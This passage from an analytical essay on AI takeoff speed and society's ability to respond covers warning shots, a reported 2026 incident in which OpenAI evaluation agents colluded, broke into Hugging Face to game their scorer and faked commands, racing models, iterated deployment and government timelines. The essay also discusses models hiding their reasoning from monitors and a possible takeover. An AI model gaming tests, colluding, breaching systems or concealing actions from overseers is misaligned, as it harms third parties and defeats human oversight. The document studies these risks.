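| 0.8 | 9.5 months | 4 months |

Starting at full automation leaves enough time in two of the three cases, while waiting for the pace to double leaves enough in only one. Anything that takes a year or more therefore has to begin before the evidence is clear. A trigger is better suited to the last step, such as switching on a system that already exists.

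Starting early can waste money or produce a safeguard designed for the wrong technology. The waste is smallest for measures that would be worth having on any timetable, such as better treatments for infectious disease or better measurements of AI progress. A costly measure is harder to justify in advance, but planners can often start with the parts that are slow but cheap, such as drafting rules, choosing a site or training staff.

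Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up are rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, so a single threshold of 2 could trigger a burdensome response too early or fail to trigger one. A graded plan would be less vulnerable to measurement error. It could start with easy steps at a speed-up of, say, 1.3, and add more burdensome ones only when several different indicators support them.

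## Would there be warning shots, and would they change anything?

If forecasters can't say when AI will become dangerous, a smaller failure might show that the danger is close. A warning shot is a failure or near miss, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger early enough to act on it. For it to help, four conditions have to hold:

1. A lesser failure happens before a catastrophic one.
2. People notice the failure and attribute it to AI.
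3. It persuades those with the power to respond.
4. Enough time remains for the response to work.

Fast progress makes the last condition much harder to meet. Suppose that, at the earlier pace, it would take three years to get from AI capable of a serious but survivable failure to AI capable of a catastrophe. If AI progress speeds up by a factor of 10, that gap shrinks to 0.3 years, or under four months. If the lesser failure happens halfway through, less than eight weeks remain before AI could cause a catastrophe.

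A shorter gap also leaves less time for a lesser failure to happen. If systems in the gap cause one serious, visible failure a year on average, at random times, the chance of at least one during a gap of *n* years is 1 − e^(−*n*).

| Speed-up factor | Length of the gap | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 95% |
| 2 | 18 months | 78% |
| 10 | Under 4 months | 26% |
| 100 | 11 days | 3% |

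The number of AI agents matters too. If progress sped up by a factor of 10 and companies ran ten times as many agents, each as likely as before to fail on any given day, the chance would return to 95%. Lesser failures could therefore be as common as before, but faster progress could still leave no time to learn from them.

The effects on the other two conditions are mixed. AI can help investigators search records, but company boards and legislators still need time to understand a failure and agree on what to do. People may also get used to frequent failures.

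### The Hugging Face incident

The best test so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in the versions customers use. It intended each agent to work alone, without general internet access.

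*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

The agents were trying to cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This gained them nothing because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

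The agents obtained some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face and used accounts on four other services. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment from OpenAI, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's own response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the three investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

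### Do smaller failures come first?

The case for expecting lesser failures is that AI progress is gradual and uneven, so some systems will be able to cause trouble before they can avoid being caught. For example, a system might trick an executive into transferring money long before any system could overthrow a government. People deceive each other before they are able to seize power, and AI systems might too. A system that its developers were about to replace might act even with little hope of success, because it would have no later chance.

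The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compares it with typical publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened files they weren't supposed to see. The newer agents worked in large teams on projects that outlasted any one of them. Both kinds of failure happened well before a catastrophe, and anyone who knew about the earlier cases had some warning of the later incident.

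But failures may not get worse gradually. If one model can barely deceive anyone and its successor can outwit its developers, there is no model in between to fail visibly. Faster progress would make these jumps in ability between successive models larger.

Similar systems could also fail together. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaws, and those flaws could carry over to the next model if the first one helps to train it. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Shared training made this joint failure more likely, but a few agents refused, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

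Concealment could prevent a warning even if AI progress were perfectly gradual. If an AI system became good at deceiving people and at judging its chances before it could take control, it would have no reason to try until it expected to succeed. The first visible attempt might then be the successful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a disaster people can survive and learn from will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI than the kind the two writers fear most.

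This argument is convincing about failed takeover attempts, which may never happen, but less so about lesser failures, because a system can cheat on a test or exceed its instructions without having a long-term plan to protect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, which helped investigators reconstruct what they had done.

The next group of agents may leave less evidence of what they did. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to do one thing but did another. These were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but people read the same transcripts. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have covered their tracks better if they had tried to fool human investigators. She isn't sure that another warning this clear will come before it is too late.

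### Recognising a warning

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was writing about the reaction to Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. One person can take an incident as a warning while another dismisses it as a minor, easily patched bug. A near miss is especially easy to dismiss because the harm that would settle the argument didn't happen.

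OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team treated it as a security fault, closed a known vulnerability and rebuilt the affected system. The company then resumed its tests. The leaders handling the outage didn't understand that agents had been communicating with each other. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

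Hugging Face noticed the larger failure first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. According to Reuters' sources, quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

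Even once everyone agreed that AI had done it, they disagreed about what it meant:

- OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.
- The security company Truesec questioned the story of a new threat from rogue AI and pointed to potentially inadequate security controls. OpenAI had apparently let its agents work on a hacking problem for days without human supervision.
- Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents.
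- Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's first statement (2026) that the incident proved something his company had long believed, that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders.

OpenAI's later findings partly support Truesec. When the company reran the evaluation with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' recorded reasoning, but hadn't used it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

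Those findings don't make the behaviour harmless, because OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Better containment would have stopped this attack but not removed the tendency behind it. Both explanations can be right, and a company that accepted only the first would probably fix its test environment and leave its training unchanged.

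A fuller investigation could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked for tools that would show how often similar behaviour occurred in training, and suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The six-day investigation was much narrower, so the incident only partly met the second condition. People knew within about a week that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but they still know much less about why the agents behaved as they did.

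### Would anyone respond?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a clear warning would lead to the right response. In August 2025, they wrote that people had responded with "a collective shrug" to earlier signs, such as models lying or trying to escape in laboratory tests. These signs were easy to excuse because they appeared only some of the time and in contrived settings. They argue that by the time AI systems escape competently, escape attempts will no longer be news.

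They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from disasters that weaker AI causes. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might answer that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. OpenAI made a milder version of this argument in its first statement about Hugging Face, when it said that advanced models needed to help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. The argument may well be correct, but people can use the same incident to argue for both more caution and faster development.

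Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as one of their historical examples. They think even a remote chance that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak should have been enough to ban the most dangerous virus research, but no global ban followed. This is good evidence that a huge shock can fail to change policy on the risk that may have caused it. It is less direct evidence of how governments would respond to an AI disaster with a known cause, because researchers still disagree about whether a leak caused the pandemic.

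Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a minor AI disaster could lead to strong limits on AI if people in government had already prepared them. The example also shows that leaders may adopt whatever plan is available, even if it doesn't fit the event.

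The case for preparing is still strong. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans for several scenarios, including a loss of control over AI, and to work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. Experts could also say in advance which observations would change their minds, making it harder to explain away awkward results or exaggerate ones that fit a favourite theory. Laws and pre-agreed triggers could turn these preparations into action, if legislators passed them in time.

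According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its AI development over safety for the first time. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and monitored models' reasoning in far more of its training and evaluation. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the affected parts of training need 20% more compute on average.

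But it is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also judged that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy already committed it to pausing development at that level. That commitment may have mattered as much as the incident.

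The response was strongest at OpenAI, the company that had the failure. Several leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. By the end of August, the incident had clearly led OpenAI to change its practices, but it had not led to a binding limit on how fast anyone could develop AI.

### Could a warning speed up a race?

A warning could even make competitors hurry, according to a game-theory model by David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players compete to deploy a very powerful AI. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize, but both suffer equally if the AI turns out to be unsafe. The payoffs are

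deploying first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − *p*)*D*

where

- *V* is the value of winning,
- *p* is the probability that the AI is safe,
- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each player,
- *I* is the cost of deploying.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*p*, however large *D* is. If *I* is 1 and *p* is 0.5, a player deploys once *V* passes 2. If *D* is 10, deploying has a positive expected value only once *V* passes 12. When *V* is between 2 and 12, each player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by coming second.

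Tan treats a warning shot as news that *D* is larger than the players thought. If *D* doubles to 20, they still deploy at 2, although deployment is now worthwhile only above 22. The warning speeds up the race if each player also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, for example if each puts its own chance of safety at 50% and the other's at 45%. Each then sees deploying first as protecting the world from a more reckless rival, and that protection seems more valuable the worse the catastrophe would be.

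The conclusion depends heavily on what the players expect from each other and what they learn. The table shows the value of *V* above which a player deploys, before and after a warning that doubles *D*.

| Assumption | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's basic model | 2 | 2 |
| Each player thinks itself slightly safer | 1 | 0 |
| The warning also halves *p*, to 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
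| If one player waits, there is a 50% chance that the other does too | 7 | 12 |

The third row uses Tan's formula. A real warning would probably lead people to believe both that AI is less safe than they thought and that a catastrophe would be worse. Winning would then be less attractive, because the winner would be less likely to get an AI it can use. Tan's discussion of warning shots considers only the change in *D*, the severity of a catastrophe.

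The last row changes the most important assumption in Tan's comparison, which is that if one player waits, its rival deploys. Under that assumption, waiting can't prevent the catastrophe. If there is some chance that both will wait, and both then get a payoff of zero, waiting can prevent it and *D* no longer cancels out. The threshold becomes (*I* + *q*(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, where *q* is the chance that the rival also waits, so a worse catastrophe makes each player more cautious. Tan notes that another game-theory study, of the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI is high enough. He thinks the AI race has already passed that point.

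Winner-takes-all is another strong assumption. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, the threshold in the basic model would double to 4, and if the players split the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. Tan also lists the identical cost of catastrophe as a limitation, but each player's *D* cancels out when it compares its own two payoffs, even if its rival's *D* is different.

The model is therefore best read as a warning about developers who believe that the race is unavoidable, that the winner gets everything, and that they are the safe ones. A failure at one company could strengthen its competitors' belief that they are the safe ones. OpenAI's pause is slight evidence against the most pessimistic version of the model, since the company slowed down without any guarantee that others would. But two weeks is a small sacrifice, and OpenAI's largest run had been on hold for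 only weeks when it published its report. Tan accepts that a warning could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers post a deposit they would lose if they deployed an AI without a safety certificate.

### How much time would remain?

The Hugging Face incident also gives a rough measure of how long people take to understand a warning. The last column of the table shows how long the AI progress since the first sign would have taken at the earlier pace, if AI had been advancing 10 times as fast.

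| Date in 2026 | Event | Progress since 12 May at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents during training | None |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees the message board and unauthorised internet access | About 5 months |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the outage | 1.5 years |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 1.6 to 1.7 years |
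| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 1.9 years |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its pause and new safeguards | 2.7 years |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 2.9 years |

The whole sequence took 106 days. If progress were 10 times faster, a gap worth three years of earlier progress would last about 110 days, leaving less than a week to act on the reports after they came out. Most of the delay came before the attack, while OpenAI had evidence of the problem but hadn't recognised its importance. If the team's observations in late May had reached the right people, they would have started work with about three months of the gap left.

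Better monitoring could shorten the delay considerably. Even if progress were ten times faster, an automatic alert and a 30-minute deadline would allow only as much progress as a few hours do at the normal pace. Finding out why a model misbehaved, retraining it, and persuading other companies or governments that they have the same problem all take much longer.

At the actual pace of AI progress in 2026, there was some time to respond after the incident, though perhaps not much. Cotra wrote in late August that leading AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She thinks such an operation could plausibly grow into a takeover as the company handed more of its work to AI. This is her personal judgement, and she acknowledges that the incident surprised her in several ways, so the date could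 easily be wrong in either direction.

Unlike other responses, a pause lengthens the gap. If the danger depends on how capable AI becomes, a company that stops training more capable models gains time to study the ones it has. But OpenAI's pause slowed only OpenAI, and its existing models could still do harm during the pause.

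## Could step-by-step release and correction keep pace?

AI companies learn about many of their models' faults only after release. In iterated deployment, a company releases a model, observes how it behaves in use, diagnoses and corrects what went wrong, and then releases a slightly more capable model. OpenAI, which calls this "iterative deployment", has long presented it as a way of making AI safe.

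OpenAI makes its fullest case for step-by-step release in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. The company once expected general AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which developers could prepare for only by treating weaker systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2. It later saw general AI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, developers can learn to make each new system safe by studying the one already in use. Real use reveals threats that theory and laboratory tests miss, and society gets time to adapt. An earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said that governments would also have time to put regulation in place. It predicted that powerful AI would make progress in the world much faster, and gave that as a reason to adjust in small steps.

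Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the 2025 post put the burden of proof in the wrong place by favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, objected to the whole approach. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it. OpenAI does say in the post that if the risks became unacceptable, it might limit a model to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed but not the AI itself. But those restrictions would address MIRI's objection only if the company recognised the danger before the release that would cause it.

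By September 2026, OpenAI's position had moved somewhat closer to that of its critics. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which goes further than withholding a release. He thinks no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

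Pachocki still wants developers to learn iteratively, building up evidence for safety as AI becomes more capable. But he expects jumps in capability over the next few years to be at least as large as the recent ones. In its 2025 post, OpenAI counted steady growth as an advantage for safety, so larger jumps would weaken its argument for learning by release.

### Smaller steps or longer ones

Step-by-step release and correction works if each step is small enough for the lessons from one model to apply to the next, if failures show up before the next step, and if people can undo the damage. Faster progress makes it hard to have both small steps and enough time between them.

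Suppose that a correction takes six months: two for a failure to appear in use, two to find the cause, and two to build and test a remedy. That isn't especially slow, given that OpenAI took three and a half months to get from the first sign of trouble to its published findings in the Hugging Face incident. If progress accelerates, a company can keep releasing a model every six months and accept bigger steps in capability, or keep the steps the same size and release more often.

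| Speed-up factor | Size of each step, with a release every six months | Time between releases, with steps of six months' worth of progress | First of these more frequent releases that can include the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months' worth | 6 months | The next one |
| 2 | 1 year's worth | 3 months | The second |
| 10 | 5 years' worth | 18 days | The tenth |

METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic. At that pace the method is strained but still usable, since a company could lengthen its release schedule a little or tolerate one more model with a known fault. At a factor of 10, nine more models would go out before the correction was ready. If the company stuck to six-month intervals instead, each release would contain five years' worth of progress, a longer span than the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

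Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would allow bigger gains per release and so remove any opportunity for society to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. For example, a moderately powerful system might be able to disrupt a hospital's computers but not a country's. If one release can do neither and the next can do both, society has no chance to learn from the smaller disaster before the larger one becomes possible.

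"Any opportunity" is probably too strong. A company that released a model every 18 days would still put moderately powerful systems into the world, and people would see some of what those systems did, but they would have only 18 days to understand each one. At a given pace of progress, smaller steps leave less time to observe each model, so a company can preserve both the step size and the observation time only by slowing down.

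Diagnosis also needs to get faster, but it may get slower. OpenAI checks how its models reason mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. They also mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages in training, which gives a model an incentive to hide things.

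Faster progress doesn't by itself make mistakes permanent, but more capable AI can cause more mistakes that can't be undone. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, but it can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once they have been published or stolen. Ord adds that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it. If it had already helped build several successors before its developers noticed, withdrawing it would not be enough.

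### Models that nobody outside has seen

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI systems before releasing them to the public, or without releasing them at all. It weakens iterated deployment because a new model can start improving its successor as soon as the company's own researchers have access to it, even if no customers do. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders being able to tell.

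If a company builds five internal generations for each one it sells, the public sees a jump five times as large as any the company saw. Outside researchers can't test the models in between, and customers and journalists can't come across their failures. The company's staff learn something from internal use, but Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the chance and the expertise to find problems as they do less of the research themselves. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders learned of its behaviour because it broke into another company.

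Holding back a release makes misuse harder, but it can therefore also widen the gap between what a company has and what the public has seen, if the company keeps using and improving its best models internally. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that the United States government asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could partly make up for the public's lack of access. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, though a few evaluators can't reproduce what a large number of users would find.

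### Why some defences keep up

A correction is also more likely to arrive in time if people can make it on a computer. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, because both are mostly digital. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can also write and test a patch, and sending out copies costs almost nothing. If AI made both hacking and patching ten times faster, users would be exposed to each flaw for a tenth of the time.

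Defences against disease depend much more on physical work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs a year to design a virus. Defenders who start on the same day need six months to design a vaccine and another year to test, manufacture and deliver it, so protection arrives six months after the virus. Now suppose that AI makes both kinds of design ten times faster and changes nothing else. The virus is ready in about five weeks, but the vaccine still takes more than a year, so people are unprotected for over 11 months instead of six.

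Chan and colleagues acknowledge that organisations could slow defenders down even in cybersecurity. A hospital that takes three months to install a patch gains little from having AI write it in three minutes. Staged release helps because a company can give a model with strong hacking skills to defenders before anyone else. Pachocki considers defence against other AI the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and thinks there is now only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. The argument is good for software but much weaker for biology, where a few weeks' head start isn't long enough to build a vaccine factory, so the physical defences would have to exist before the release.

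### Could the corrections speed up too?

The six-month example is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI can help with safety research and testing. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have already produced better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. Pachocki points out that much of the progress on alignment and monitoring has come from general progress in AI. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models began to reason in words.

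If AI made diagnosis and repair ten times faster, those four months would shrink to 12 days. The two months of waiting for the failure to appear would remain, making the total about two and a half months, which is still two years' worth of progress at a speed-up factor of 10. Large-scale simulated testing could shorten the wait for some failures, such as one that happens once in a million conversations. It would help less with harms that build up slowly, such as people coming to depend on an AI system, or with an agent that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave.

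Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation within the company, and society's efforts to understand and respond. OpenAI's statements about its own methods give this some support. Pachocki writes that current training improves easily measured skills faster than others, and OpenAI conceded in 2025 that safety is harder to measure than the ability to solve mathematical problems. People would also have to check the work of an automated safety researcher, so automation would solve only part of the problem.

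Chan and colleagues allow that AI may also become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so in general. That would let society learn in stages. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at planning can show people what superhuman ability looks like without being able to do much damage. How much this helps depends on which skills come first. Pachocki argues that AI can become very dangerous without surpassing every human ability. Hacking, the skill an AI would use to escape its test environment, is already among its strongest.

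Slow adoption might also give society more time to respond. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect general AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, society will have years to watch AI at work in factories and hospitals and correct what goes wrong. This would help with risks that grow with use, such as job losses. It wouldn't help with risks from internal deployment, because AI companies adopt their own models at once. Slow adoption would also delay defences.

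### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

If corrections can't keep up, the alternative is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities increase. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. It also noted that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for capabilities to advance slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

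On 30 November he announced some first steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026):

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted this. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
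- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists this among the company's voluntary steps.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

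In the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run can set its progress back by only a few days because its other research continues. Its staff can still test new algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models, and the run can use what they have learned when it starts in January. The main loss is that a better model becomes available for research six weeks late. If that model would have made research 7% faster than the current best one, the loss is 7% of six weeks, or about three days. (The 7% is an illustration, chosen to match the estimate.) If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would have lost the full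 six weeks.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic was really pausing, or had finished a round of pretraining and was moving its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out from the announcement, though another commenter pointed out that an insider might expose such a public deception.

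The 14-day wait would probably do more, even though it sounds smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model and acts on the feedback loop itself. This assumes Anthropic would keep it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence. The 60-day figure comes from Amodei's proposal that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

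| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the project's modelling, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes his figures as medians of very wide distributions. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

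Waiting before using each new model gains only limited time, because research continues with the best model already in use, which, as Gould and Bostock note, is only slightly behind. If progress is twice as fast as normal, a model that is 14 days older is behind by four weeks of normal progress, and at ten times the normal pace it is behind by 20 weeks. The same wait therefore has more effect as progress gets faster, which may be why Lifland's estimated delay doubles between the two milestones. The wait also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and so limits how fast the loop can run.

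The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says the offer amounts to slowing to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Even if each wait delayed everything by its full length, six waits would add only 12 weeks. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait would provide about four months.

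The two-to-three-day estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic does with the six weeks. A model that starts training with better alignment methods and better-protected weights could be safer even if it arrives almost as soon. But the estimate also suggests that the delay sets Anthropic back less than Amodei implies when he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers may get the next model six weeks later, but if the estimate is right, Anthropic has given up only a few days of research progress, and its competitors could delay for as long without losing much progress either.

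## Could laws and governments respond in time?

Governments usually need years to write a law about AI. They can act within days when they already have the legal power. But when the US government acted that quickly in June 2026, it gave the company involved few reasons and may not have had the authority it claimed.

### From proposal to effect

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

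The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for an intelligence explosion, took effect sooner, in August 2025. The original proposal had no rules for such models, and even at the ordinary pace of progress it was out of date before it became law. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating the rest.

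American states have been quicker. In January 2025, a California senator introduced SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But he had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so California needed almost two years in all. New York legislators introduced a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in March 2025. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027.

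The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The task force that oversees it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Control standards and board reviews follow in January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

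The last column of the table shows how much progress, measured at the earlier pace, would happen during each response if progress were ten times faster.

| Response | Period | Length | Progress at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | Proposal in April 2021 to December 2027 | 6.6 years | 66 years |
| RAISE Act | Introduction in March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 months | 18 years |
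| SB 53 | Introduction in January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months | 10 years |
| White House accord | Signing to the deadline for auditors | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| US order on two Anthropic models | Order to the return of public access | 18 days | 6 months |

If a century of progress took a decade, the EU's timeline would be like proposing a rule in 1925 and applying it to the technology of 1991. Legislators might go faster in an emergency, but few of them saw AI as one in 2021. In 2008 the US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, even though the House of Representatives rejected the first version. Treasury officials had sketched a rescue plan five months before the collapse.

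### Eighteen days in June

The fastest government response to an AI model so far needed no new law. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

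Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no trusted process for checking the claim or choosing a proportionate remedy. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The government relied on a 2018 export law, but it is unclear whether a foreigner's use of a model on an American server counts as an export, since the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks.

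The government had also been in a public dispute with Anthropic since March, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so some people suspected retaliation. Rasser thinks a proper process is needed whether or not they were right. He proposes a security review agency with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. His proposal seems right, because the government could issue the June order quickly by using a power it already had, and most of the order's faults came from the lack of an agreed procedure for using that power.

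### Deciding in advance

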